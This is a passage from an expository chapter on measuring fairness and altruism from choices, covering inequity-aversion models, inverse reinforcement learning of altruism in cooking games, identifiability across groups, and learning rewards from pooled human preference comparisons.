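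These figures may overstate the preference for fair chances. Someone who maximises expected utility but makes random errors will often choose an intermediate probability when nearly all the options are intermediate, and would also fail the strict test. The payment rule could have had the opposite effect. The computer picked one member of each pair at random and paid both according to that person's decisions, so the two already had an equal chance of determining the payments. Subjects who took this into account may have seen less reason to equalise chances within a decision.

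### A model with separate attitudes to risk and to fair chances

Saito's model makes a questionable prediction about risk when a curved U replaces Fehr and Schmidt's straight lines. The first term depends only on average payoffs, so people with a high δ should tolerate more risk, even in gambles where both people always receive the same amount. Feldman and López Vargas found no such relationship between how much people shared chances and how much risk they took.

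One model measures inequality of chances by comparing all the payoffs each person could receive and how likely each payoff is. If both people face the same gamble, the penalty for unequal chances is zero. A second penalty covers unequal outcomes, and δ is the weight on the first penalty relative to the second. When both people always receive the same amount, both penalties are zero and only the decision-maker's attitude to risk affects the choice.

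For a single prize, the penalty for unequal chances is proportional to (2p − 1)², the squared difference between the two people's chances. This is the same curve as in the Karni and Safra example above, so the model is consistent with people keeping a 90% chance. It can also explain why someone would randomise between €7.50 for themselves and €5 each.

Feldman and López Vargas fitted their model to the 118 subjects whose choices were reasonably consistent. The median δ was 0.21, so the typical subject cared more about equal outcomes than about equal chances, but a third of subjects had a δ above 0.5. To compare the model with Saito's, they repeatedly left out a random tenth of each person's decisions and predicted them from the rest. Overall, their model predicted better than Saito's, and better than a version of Saito's with a curved U and the same number of parameters as theirs. But they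 designed both the model and the tasks, so a test on somebody else's data would be more convincing.

### What to do when such choices appear in the data

When people choose coin tosses, an analyst should first check whether noise could explain it. Suppose the options are keeping a prize, giving it away and tossing a coin for it. Under expected utility, the value of the toss is always halfway between the values of the other two options. The softmax rule then never gives the toss a probability above one third, at any temperature, and never makes it more likely than the better of the two outcomes. The one-third limit also applies to any group of such people. The 28% in Munich is below this limit, so the evidence against noise there comes from the mug experiment. The 67% who tossed a coin for the sweet are well above it.

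The analyst can also easily test for indifference by adding a small amount to one of the two outcomes and repeating the question. Someone who was indifferent will now take the improved outcome, while someone who values the fair chance will still choose the toss if the addition is small enough.

If the preference remains after both checks, fitting an expected-utility model will distort the other estimates. In such a model, a coin toss can be nearly as good as keeping the prize only if the person is nearly indifferent between keeping the prize and losing all of it to somebody else. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that requires β to be close to 1 + α, which is outside their limits. The fit may instead raise the temperature and classify a principled person as erratic.

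A better approach is to add a parameter for fair chances and collect the choices that identify it. Choices between splits without risk show how much weight the chooser puts on the other person's payoff, and choices between gambles that always pay both people the same amount show the chooser's attitude to risk. Gambles that pay one person or the other show how much the chooser minds unequal outcomes, and letting the chooser set each person's probability of winning shows how much they mind unequal chances. Saito's model is adequate if people either keep the prize or toss a fair coin for it. If many choose probabilities between these two, the analyst needs a curved penalty for unequal chances, such as Feldman and López Vargas's.

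The utility scales from the VNM procedure remain usable if the reference gambles give everyone the same amount. In the earlier example, where (9, 5) was as good as a 74% chance of (10, 10), Saito's model gives 74% for every δ, because that gamble involves no inequality of chances or outcomes. A reference gamble between (10, 0) and (0, 10) would mix the value of the outcomes with the value of a fair draw.

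Predicting a sequence of choices also requires a record of earlier draws. Once the coin has favoured one child, Machina's mother faces her original choice again, so a model that considers only her present options predicts that she will keep tossing forever. Saito's formula makes the same prediction for the person with δ = 0.95 after they win the toss, because another toss is worth 4.65 to them and keeping the prize is worth only 4. Machina answers that the mother takes into account that the losing child has already had a fair chance. The model should therefore evaluate the whole procedure from the start, including the results that did not occur.

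## Inferring both parts from behaviour over time

In the experiments described so far, a single decision determined what everyone received. In daily life, people mostly help or obstruct each other through many small actions whose effects come later. A cook who hands a colleague a tomato earns nothing from doing so, and the colleague earns nothing until the soup is ready. To infer a social preference from such behaviour, the analyst has to work out what each action leads to.

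To model behaviour over time, inverse reinforcement learning gives each action a long-run value, Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted rewards expected afterwards. The softmax rule then applies to these values instead of immediate payoffs, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ).

Suppose a cook can hand over the tomato or keep it. Handing it over delays the cook's soup, which lowers the cook's long-run value by 0.3, and speeds up the colleague's soup, which raises the colleague's long-run value by 0.6. If the cook hands it over half the time, the two options must be equally good to the cook, so 0.6λ = 0.3 and λ is 0.5. The calculation is this simple only because we already know what a soup is worth to each of them.

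### When the analyst knows each person's payoff

Many games have a score that shows what each outcome is worth to each player. *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004) used one called Colored Trails, in which players move a piece across a board and give up a tile of the right colour for each step. One player proposed a swap of tiles, and the other accepted or refused. Players earned 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each unused tile, and lost 10 for every square they finished short of the goal, with each point worth one cent.

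Because the score showed how much every deal was worth to each player, Gal and colleagues only had to estimate how responders weighed four features of a deal: the responder's own gain, the total gain, the difference between the two gains and the difference between the final scores. They fitted the weights to 192 games played by 32 people, using a softmax rule and a mixture of types. A computer player then used the fitted model to choose its offers to ten new people. Over 21 games it earned 2,880 points, compared with 2,440 for human proposers in the same positions. Another computer player, which made the most profitable offer that left the responder no worse off, earned 2,100.

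The model predicted well, but its weights are hard to interpret because a responder's own gain is half the sum of the total gain and the difference between the gains. Raising the weight on own gain by 2 and lowering the other two weights by 1 therefore leaves every utility unchanged, apart from a constant that comes from how Gal and colleagues rescaled the features. The weights in a model like this may not show how selfish people are, even if the model can predict which offers they will accept.

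*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) applied IRL to people with no stake of their own. Participants chose one drink for two guests after seeing how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example, someone who wants the guests to be equally happy picks the first drink, which gives them utilities of 3 and 4, and someone who cares most about the less happy guest picks the second (5 and 8). The third drink has the highest total (4 and 11), and the fourth makes one guest as happy as possible (2 and 12).

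Gates and colleagues estimated the weights on these four goals with *maximum-entropy IRL*, in which the probability of a series of actions rises exponentially with its total reward. For a single choice, this is the softmax rule. Concern for the less happy guest best explained participants' choices, which were also consistent with maximising the total and, to a lesser extent, with equality. In tasks with several steps, participants looked after whoever would be worse off at the end instead of judging each step separately. These choices show what people want from a neutral decision-maker, but participants' own interests were not at stake, so the choices cannot show how people weigh fairness against self-interest.

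### Altruism learned from two groups of people

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used IRL to learn how much people help when helping slows them down. Their task was a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen and earned 10 points for each onion soup they delivered within 60 seconds. The left chef had onions close to the stove, while the right chef had to walk much further. The left chef could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this left less time to cook.

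The participants were 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round they played on the left. They believed the other chef was a person, but it was a program that called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Culture may not explain the whole gap, because 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues found that gender was also related to sharing.

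To learn a reward function for each group, the researchers extracted 2,958 episodes from the first round. In each episode, a participant picked up an onion and put it either in their own pot or on the bridge. About 16% of the onions went to the bridge. A neural network assigned a reward to each state of the kitchen, based on 18 numbers such as the chef's position and whether the other chef held an onion. A learning algorithm trained an agent to maximise these rewards and compared how often the agent and the participants reached each state. It then raised the rewards of states the participants reached more often, lowered those of states they reached less often, and repeated the process.

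On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the learned reward for the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The agent trained on the Latino group also valued sharing more in six new kitchen layouts, without further training.

In a more ambitious test, the agents chose at each step whether to keep their money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers transferred the two rewards to this task by hand, treating "the other chef has an onion" as "the other agent has money". The agent with the higher reward for the other's money donated more often, but the set-up almost guarantees this. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that future studies should check whether Latino and White people differ in the same way when they play the donation game themselves.

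The values 0.27 and 0.08 do not separate altruism from self-interest, although they resemble altruism weights. The method attached rewards to features of the kitchen and did not use the participant's score as the self-interested part. A participant would put onions on the bridge whether they wanted the other chef to succeed or found it awkward to ignore a call for help. The other chef always wanted the same thing, so one cannot tell from the data which motive a participant had. Participants received $2 however many soups they delivered, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay.

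### When the analyst knows neither part

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a parent who plays weak moves at chess so that a child can enjoy winning. An observer who assumes that the parent wants to win will take the parent for a poor player, while one who assumes that the parent plays well will conclude that the parent likes losing. To see that the parent cares about the child, the observer needs to know what the parent wants when playing somebody else.

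A small example shows the problem. Someone can bring about one of three outcomes, and behaves as if these had rewards (4, 2, 0). This is the person's *effective reward*, which includes any concern for the partner. The person may be selfish, with an own reward of (4, 2, 0). But if the partner's own reward is (2, 2, 0), the person may equally be an altruist with λ = 1 and an own reward of (2, 0, 0), because the person's and partner's own rewards add up to (4, 2, 0). Every value of λ fits, as long as the person's own reward changes to match. The table shows four of these explanations and what each predicts for a new partner whose own reward is (0, 2, 2).

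| Explanation | Own reward | Effective reward with first partner | Effective reward with new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful, λ = −1 | (6, 4, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (6, 2, −2) |
| Selfish, λ = 0 | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Partly altruistic, λ = 0.5 | (3, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Altruistic, λ = 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |

No amount of data from choices with the first partner would distinguish the selfish person from the altruist. With the new partner, the selfish person still prefers the first outcome, while the altruist is indifferent between all three. At τ = 1, the selfish person chooses the third outcome less than 2% of the time and the altruist chooses it a third of the time, so a single choice of it favours altruism by about 21 to 1. The analyst can also calculate λ directly, because the utility gap between the first and third outcomes is 4 − 4λ with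 the new partner. A gap of 2, for example, means that λ is 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the analyst knows what both partners want, but usually the analyst has to infer that too, from the behaviour of partners who may themselves be altruistic or spiteful. Adding a constant to all of a person's rewards changes no choice, so with three outcomes the analyst has two reward differences per person to estimate. One pair therefore has six unknowns, made up of four own-reward differences and two values of λ. The analyst can infer only four effective differences from the pair's behaviour, which is too few for a unique solution. Three people observed in all three possible pairs have nine unknowns and twelve effective differences, although this count alone does not prove that the solution is unique.

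### The ambiguity within a single group

Villin and Dimitrakakis extended this idea to behaviour over time in a paper for the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. In a group g of n people, person i has the effective reward

$$R_{g,i} = r_i(s, a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \in g,\; k \neq i} r_k(s, a_k)$$

where r is each person's own reward, s is the state and a is that person's action. If everyone has λ = −1, the effective rewards add up to zero and the game is pure conflict. If everyone has λ = n − 1, they all maximise the same total.

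Each person's own reward depends only on the state and on their own action. People therefore help or harm each other by changing the state, for example when one cook leaves a tomato within another's reach. The model assumes that λ is the same towards everyone and that people know each other's own rewards.

The best action for one person depends on what the others do, so the model needs a rule for the whole group. Villin and Dimitrakakis use the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each person follows the softmax rule given how the others actually behave. Their β is the rationality parameter in this rule and corresponds to 1/τ. It is unrelated to the β for dislike of being ahead.

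Even if the analyst knew everyone's λ, watching one group would leave its members' own rewards ambiguous. For example, one cook might earn 1 for delivering a soup and discount rewards by 10% for each step of delay. Another cook might discount at the same rate but earn 0.9 for picking up the soup, lose 0.1 for each step spent carrying it, and earn nothing for delivering it. If each cook picks up the soup, carries it for one step and then delivers it, the first has a discounted reward of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second has 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81. The totals are equal however long the walk takes, so the cooks behave identically.

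In general, behaviour stays the same if we add

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} T_a(s' \mid s)\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

to a person's reward, where γ is the discount factor, φ is any function of the state, and T_a gives the probability of each next state s′ when the person takes action a and the others behave as usual. The person receives the discounted value of φ on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. In the example, φ is 1 while the cook holds a soup and 0 otherwise.

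### What a second group adds

The two cooks behave differently with a partner who often snatches the soup first. The first cook has less reason to reach for it, because the attempt may not lead to a delivery. The second earns 0.9 for the attempt itself, so reaching is no less attractive with the new partner. A new partner changes what a person's actions lead to, which can rule out explanations that fitted the behaviour in the old group.

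Villin and Dimitrakakis give an exact condition for two groups to be different enough. Let T_a and T′_a be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two groups when the person takes action a. With |S| states and m actions, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T_{a_1} & I-\gamma T'_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma T_{a_m} & I-\gamma T'_{a_m} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

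where I is the identity matrix. This is the highest rank that the matrix can have. The condition fails if the others behave alike in both groups, because the left and right halves are then the same and the rank is at most |S|. Replacing one colleague with another who works in exactly the same way therefore adds no information.

They prove in their main theorem that if every person appears in two groups that satisfy this condition, the observed behaviour determines each λ exactly and each person's own reward up to a constant. One extra person is enough to form these groups, so for a task done in pairs, the analyst needs to observe three people in all three possible pairs.

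The proof starts from the assumption that the analyst has the wrong λ for somebody, say Ann, and rules out each change that could hide the mistake. Changing the long-run values cannot hide it, because the rank condition allows them to shift only by a constant. Changing Ann's own reward cannot hide it either, because her behaviour with Ben and her behaviour with Carl would require different changes. The only other option, rescaling Ben's and Carl's rewards, fails because the rescaled rewards would no longer fit their own behaviour.

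The proof covers these adjustments one at a time, not in combination, so the exact condition may need to be somewhat stronger. There is also an exception when Ann's partners are equally content in every state, because nothing she does can then help or harm them, and her λ has no effect on her behaviour.

The word "exactly" also depends on the assumption that everyone has the same τ. Suppose Ben is twice as noisy as Ann. An analyst who assumes they are equally noisy will estimate Ben's rewards at half their true size and Ann's λ towards him at twice its true size. Measuring how much one person cares about another's welfare requires a common scale for both people's welfare, which here comes from assuming equal noise.

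### Two ways of computing the estimates

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a known τ. With limited data, Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayesian inference. Both their methods start from a uniform prior on λ between −5 and 5 and average over the possible values of τ.

The *direct reward posterior* takes a candidate set of own rewards and λ values, computes the equilibrium for every group, and checks how probable the observed actions are in that equilibrium. Bayes' rule then combines the groups:

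$$P(r, \lambda \mid \text{data}) \propto P(r)\,P(\lambda) \prod_{g} P(\text{actions in group } g \mid r, \lambda)$$

Each candidate has to fit the behaviour of all the groups at once. The method is slow because it must solve a new game for every candidate and every group.

It also relies on the claim that a given set of rewards has only one quantal response equilibrium, which isn't true of every game. Suppose two people each earn 4 if they choose the same one of two doors and nothing otherwise. At τ = 1, there is one equilibrium where each chooses the left door 98% of the time and another where each chooses the right door 98% of the time. If the computer finds the left-door equilibrium while the people play the right-door one, it will reject the correct rewards. The theorem does not have this problem, because it works backwards from the equilibrium that people actually play.

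The *policy-oriented reward posterior* also avoids solving games. It first estimates how each person behaves in each group, without asking why. It then takes a candidate set of rewards and λ values and calculates how each person would respond, under the softmax rule, to the others' estimated behaviour. The mismatch for the group is

$$\Delta = \max_i \sum_s \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sigma_i(a \mid s)}$$

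where π is the estimated behaviour and σ is the softmax response. Each group multiplies the candidate's plausibility by exp(−cΔ), where c sets how strictly the analyst penalises mismatches.

In the three-outcome example, suppose the person chooses each outcome a third of the time with the new partner. At τ = 1, the mismatch is 0 for the altruistic explanation and about 1.04 for the selfish one. With c = 5, the altruistic explanation becomes about 185 times more plausible than the selfish one.

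This method still makes an assumption about how people choose, because Δ measures the distance from softmax behaviour, although Villin and Dimitrakakis present it as free of such assumptions. It does tolerate departures from softmax to which the direct method would assign very low probability. Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried a version in which Δ is the most that anybody could gain by switching to their best policy.

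### Results with simulated agents

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four simulated agents made four possible groups of three. Villin and Dimitrakakis drew each agent's λ at random from −5 to 5 and set its own reward to 1 for some combinations of state and action and 0 for the rest. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among the four.

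The table shows the mean squared error in λ, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The last two rows show existing methods for multi-agent IRL. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted them to estimate λ but did not extend them to several groups.

| Method | Error with four groups | Error with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, distance from softmax | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, gain from switching | 0.392 | 1.431 |
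| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Multi-agent marginal Q-learning | – | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | – | 3.313 |

With the same amount of data, using several groups instead of one reduced the best method's error in λ by a factor of about 15 and its error in own rewards by a factor of about 7. The direct method did well even with one group. This is consistent with the theory, because prior assumptions about rewards can favour one explanation over others that fit the data equally well. The direct method was less reliable in games with four players. It also took about 6,200 seconds with several groups, compared with 384 seconds for the best method.

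The estimates depend on those prior assumptions. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's further tests, both methods did poorly when the prior on own rewards was very narrow or very wide, and the estimates of own rewards were no better than guesses when the prior was almost flat. Both methods also did poorly when the simulated agents behaved almost randomly or almost perfectly. Random behaviour gives little information about rewards, and perfect behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much.

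An error of 0.024 is also larger than it sounds. If a random guess means drawing λ evenly from −5 to 5, its mean squared error is about 16.7, and 0.024 of that is a typical error of about 0.6 in λ. The strong and moderate altruists in Bruhin and colleagues' study differed by 0.71 when ahead and by 0.12 when behind. The method can therefore distinguish a committed altruist from a spiteful person, but its error would hide most of the differences between ordinary people.

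### The cooking task

Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with 3,420 states, in which two of three chefs worked each shift. One chef earned a reward for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All three were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The method had to learn enough about the chefs from 1,000 recordings to build an AI partner with any chosen level of altruism.

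The AI replaced one of the chefs. Its reward was that chef's estimated own reward plus λ_AI times the remaining chef's, with λ_AI ranging from −8 to 8. The remaining chef then pursued only their own reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis compared how well this chef did with how well the chef would have done beside an AI that knew everyone's true rewards.

Villin and Dimitrakakis report an average error in the remaining chef's results of 0.025 when the best method had seen all three pairs, and 0.330 when it had seen only one. With marginal Q-learning, the error was 0.450, and making the AI more altruistic did not help the remaining chef and sometimes did harm. An AI that is wrong about what its partner wants will pursue the wrong goal more strongly as λ_AI rises.

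The experiment mainly shows success in estimating the chefs' own rewards, because the AI uses those estimates and ignores the estimated λ. The error in λ was 0.008 with all three pairs. If a random guess again covers the range from −5 to 5, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26, which is as large as the whole range from which the chefs' λ came. An AI can help a mildly spiteful person get what they want for themselves without knowing exactly how spiteful they are.

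### From simulated agents to people

These experiments test parameter recovery on simulated agents that follow the softmax equilibrium, have a fixed λ and know each other's rewards, as the model assumes. The results show that the calculation works when the model is right, but they don't show whether people behave like the model.

The amount of data needed is an obstacle. The 1,000 recordings in the cooking task contain a million steps, or about 278 hours of play at one action per second, whereas Oliveira and colleagues had roughly ten onions per participant. Much of this data is used to learn a separate reward for every combination of state and action. An analyst studying real people would have to describe each person's own reward with a few features, such as soups delivered and distance walked. That brings back the risk in Oliveira and colleagues' study that a feature, such as an onion on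 the bridge, could reflect either part of the reward.

People also often don't know what their colleagues want. Suppose Ann keeps handing Ben tomatoes because she believes he enjoys cooking, when all he wants is to deliver soup. She gives up time without helping Ben, so the method may infer that she likes handing over tomatoes and has a λ near zero. In an experiment, displaying everyone's score, as Oliveira and colleagues did, reduces this problem. In a workplace, the analyst should prefer data from people who have worked together for some time.

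The assumption that λ is fixed is doubtful even within a few minutes of play. In the second round of Oliveira and colleagues' experiment, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where the program on the left gave onions to a random half of them. Back on the left in the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than in the first round, while the others shared about as much. Ann may therefore be kinder to Ben than to Carl if Ben is helpful and Carl is not. A model with one λ for Ann would have to explain the difference through what she wants for herself, and the error would carry over to her next partner.

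The model also has no term for fairness in the strict sense, although the 2025 version called λ a "fairness level". An inequity-averse person has a positive λ when ahead and a negative λ when behind, so the fitted λ would be some average of the two that depends on how often the person was ahead.

Adding α and β to the model is difficult because inequity aversion depends on who is ahead, which in turn depends on the constant in each person's own reward. An analyst can infer altruism without knowing this constant, because it never changes which action helps somebody most. But if the analyst cannot tell from the data whether Ann's rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3, they cannot tell whether she is doing better than Ben. They would have to know the payoffs, or find the point at which Ann's treatment of Ben changes and assume that she considers them equal there.

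The analyst would also have to decide over what period people compare themselves. Two chefs who take turns delivering soup are unequal at every delivery but almost equal over the whole shift. If Fehr and Schmidt's penalty applies at each step, both chefs suffer from inequality throughout the shift, and an inequity-averse chef has no special reason to take turns. If it applies to running totals, taking turns is the best way to keep the penalty small, but the state has to include how much each chef has earned so far, which multiplies the number of states. Most people would probably call the alternating chefs fair, so running totals are the better starting point.

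## Learning one reward without separating the parts

Every method so far requires the analyst to decide in advance what counts as self-interest and what form concern for others can take. Developers of AI systems often skip both decisions and learn a single reward from people's judgements.

### From comparisons to a reward

The procedure has three steps.

1. Show people pairs of options, such as two splits of money, two answers from a chatbot or two recordings of a robot, and note which one they prefer.
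2. Fit a reward function R, usually a neural network, that predicts these preferences.
3. Train a system by reinforcement learning to earn as much of this reward as possible.

To connect rewards with preferences, developers usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry rule* from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

This is the softmax rule with τ = 1. If people prefer A with probability p, then R(A) − R(B) is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1 when p is 73%. As with the fairness formulas, we fit R by searching for the values that make the recorded preferences most probable. For a recording with many steps, R is the sum of the rewards at each step. Christiano and colleagues used this approach with neural networks in 2017, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt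 and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

Learning a single reward means the developer doesn't have to choose a fairness formula, and so can't choose the wrong one. Fehr and Schmidt's linear penalty cannot explain intermediate gifts, and CES cannot explain envy. A large enough network can learn both patterns from the data, along with others that nobody has named.

The method still assumes, through the Bradley-Terry rule, that each option has a score that does not depend on the alternatives. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on whose preferences such systems learn, warns that this treats preferences that change with context as irrational. Players in the dictator game who give less when they could also take money have such preferences. The rule can represent these preferences only if the description of each option includes the other available options.

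Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so a reward that depends only on outcomes cannot express a preference for fair chances. To preserve that preference, the developer has to let people compare whole procedures and make the reward depend on the procedure used.

### How well flexible models predict choices

The best evidence for learning without a formula comes from research on prediction. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games. In each game, two players chose between two options at the same time, and the payoffs depended on both choices. The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the eight payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each option.

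They then scored other models by *completeness*, on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and the network gets 100%. Nash equilibrium, which assumes all players respond perfectly to one another, reached only 22%. Models that allow for noise, risk aversion and limited reasoning about the other player reached 82 to 86%. In Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same title, the network explained 92% of the variation in choice rates between games, while the best models with fixed parameters explained about 79%.

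Utility in all of these models depends only on the player's own payoff, with no fairness term, so the comparison does not show that a network would beat Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Concern for the other player may account for some of the gap. In the preprint, choices looked noisier the more a player's highest possible payoff exceeded the opponent's, and this feature had the strongest link to noise of those the researchers identified. They interpret this as a sign that such games are harder, and people did take longer over the games that their overall difficulty index rated as complex. But a player who gave up money to avoid getting too far ahead would also look noisy in a model without fairness.

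Zhu and colleagues also tested a model that kept the formula for noisy choice but let neural networks set the amount of noise and the depth of reasoning for each game. It reached 97%, and giving up the formula altogether added only three points. The result fits an expectation in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) that machine learning would predict human decisions better with enough data, and better still with help from psychological theory. A model of fairness could likewise keep ρ and σ and let a network adjust them to the situation.

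In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built a more general predictor, also called Centaur, by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. For participants left out of the training, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response people actually chose, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

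This average covers memory, learning, gambling and much else, so it is only indirect evidence about fairness. In one test with four classic economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but those of artificial players with only 35%. Binz and colleagues also report good predictions in economic games and moral decisions that were not in the training transcripts. However, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging such a model requires examining its training data carefully. This is especially important for well-known games, because Llama may have learned their typical results from published papers before Binz and colleagues trained it further.

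Language models can also supply the reward directly. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon and colleagues gave a language model a few examples of how a user judged ultimatum-game offers, then trained an agent using the model's judgments of new offers as the reward. This requires much less data, but each judgment still mixes the user's self-interest with their sense of fairness.

### Pooling people who disagree

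Zhu and colleagues' network predicts the share of people who choose an option. A reward fitted to everyone's comparisons does roughly the same, and it can predict that share correctly even if it doesn't describe any individual correctly.

Suppose Dana prefers (7, 1) to (5, 5) 90% of the time, and Eli prefers it 20% of the time. If they answer equally often, the pooled rate is 55%. The table shows the reward difference the Bradley-Terry rule assigns at that rate, and how the difference changes if one of them answers more questions.

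| Source of the answers | Rate of preferring (7, 1) | R(7, 1) − R(5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dana alone | 90% | 2.20 |
| Eli alone | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both, equally often | 55% | 0.20 |
| Both, Dana twice as often | 67% | 0.69 |
| Both, Eli twice as often | 43% | −0.27 |

A difference of 0.20 describes someone who is nearly indifferent, although Dana and Eli both have clear preferences. The average of their own differences would be 0.41. The rule can't represent disagreement between people, so it treats the disagreement as randomness in a single person.

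A system that picks the option with the higher reward will then choose (7, 1) every time, but if Eli answers twice as often as Dana, it will choose (5, 5) every time. The system's policy on fairness therefore depends on who answered more questions. *Whose?* notes that people who rate a lot dominate the training data of language models in the same way. Giving each person equal weight would remove the dependence on the number of answers, but the learned reward would still match neither person's.

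Developers can detect this problem by asking people the same question twice, with enough time in between that they don't just repeat a remembered answer. If each person had a 55% chance of choosing (7, 1), about half would give the same answer both times (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). In a group split equally between people like Dana and people like Eli, 75% would. Developers who also record who gave which answer can use a mixture model like Bruhin and colleagues' to fit a separate reward for each type. If answers are anonymous and each person answers only one question, developers can't tell the two cases apart.

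### The question that the rater answered

Dana and Eli could be the same person. If raters are told only to choose the better split, they may imagine being the first recipient or may judge as outsiders. A selfish person who imagines receiving the first amount gets 2 more coins from (7, 1) than from (5, 5), and with τ = 0.91 would choose (7, 1) 90% of the time. As an outsider, the same person might choose (5, 5), which is equal and has the higher total.

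People answer differently when asked how they want to be treated and when asked what they think is just. Participants in Gates and colleagues' drinks task, who had no stake in the result, favoured the less happy guest, while Stanley and colleagues' players gave most weight to their own payoff. A reward fitted to a mixture of both kinds of answer measures neither preference accurately.

*Whose?* calls the general difficulty the *inversion problem*. People's behaviour depends on their circumstances as well as their views, so the same behaviour can have different causes. In its example, a professor writes 800-word reviews of research papers, while a postdoc with a 60-hour week writes 400-word reviews at midnight. The postdoc may be just as expert, but a system that treats length as a sign of quality will learn mostly from the professor. The wording of a question is also one of a rater's circumstances.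 If the developer does not record it, no later analysis can separate its effect from the rater's values.

The simplest remedy is to state the role in the instructions, for example "you will receive the first amount" or "two strangers will receive these amounts". In existing data, comparing choices when the two amounts are swapped gives some indication of which role raters assumed. An impartial judge chooses (5, 5) over (7, 1) as often as over (1, 7). A rater who imagines being the first recipient may prefer (7, 1) to (5, 5), but will almost never choose (1, 7) over it.

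### Why the concern for others cannot be adjusted later

A developer may later want a system that gives less weight to fairness, or one that ignores a user's envy. A single reward has no separate term to change, and the data don't determine how to separate one out.

Suppose a network has learned the reward 0.6x + 0.4y for splits where the person is ahead. One developer divides this into a self-interested part, x, and a fairness part, −0.4(x − y). Another divides it into a self-interested part, 0.6x, and an altruistic part, 0.4y. Each then halves the social part. The first developer's reward becomes 0.8x + 0.2y, and the system chooses (12, 1), valued at 9.8, over (10, 8), valued at 9.6. The second developer's reward becomes 0.6x + 0.2y, and the system chooses (10, 8), valued at 7.6, over (12, 1), valued at 7.4. No comparison in the data can distinguish the two original divisions, because both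 add up to the same reward.

This ambiguity remains when analysts use an explicit formula, but they have to settle it openly by defining self-interested utility. If the network's inputs are labelled payoffs, a developer can still vary x and y one at a time and fit such a formula to the results. The developer cannot do this when the input is a paragraph of text or a video of a kitchen, because such inputs have no separate y to vary.

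A developer also cannot reuse the reward with new people, because it does not show how much of the chooser's behaviour came from concern for the original people. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated kitchen, an AI using a method built for a single group failed to help the remaining chef.

### One reward for each value

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a middle course: learning a separate reward for each named value, then estimating how much weight each person gives it. Developers have to list the values, but they don't need a formula for any of them.

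First, experts compare recordings of behaviour with respect to one value at a time. They also state how much better one recording is than the other, as a number between 0 and 1, because the order alone would not fix the scale on which the values are later added up. A network then learns a reward for that value by the Bradley-Terry rule. Next, maximum-entropy IRL estimates the weights w from a person's own behaviour, using

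$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_i w_{ji}\, R_i(s,a)$$

where R_i is the reward for value i and w_{ji} is the weight that person j gives it.

Suppose a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Someone who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. They take the motorway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency, which they care about more.

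Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in two settings. In one, firefighters balanced professional practice against saving as many people as possible. The method learned each value from 10,000 comparisons, recovered the agents' weights to within about 0.002, and predicted over 99% of their preferences between new pairs of recordings.

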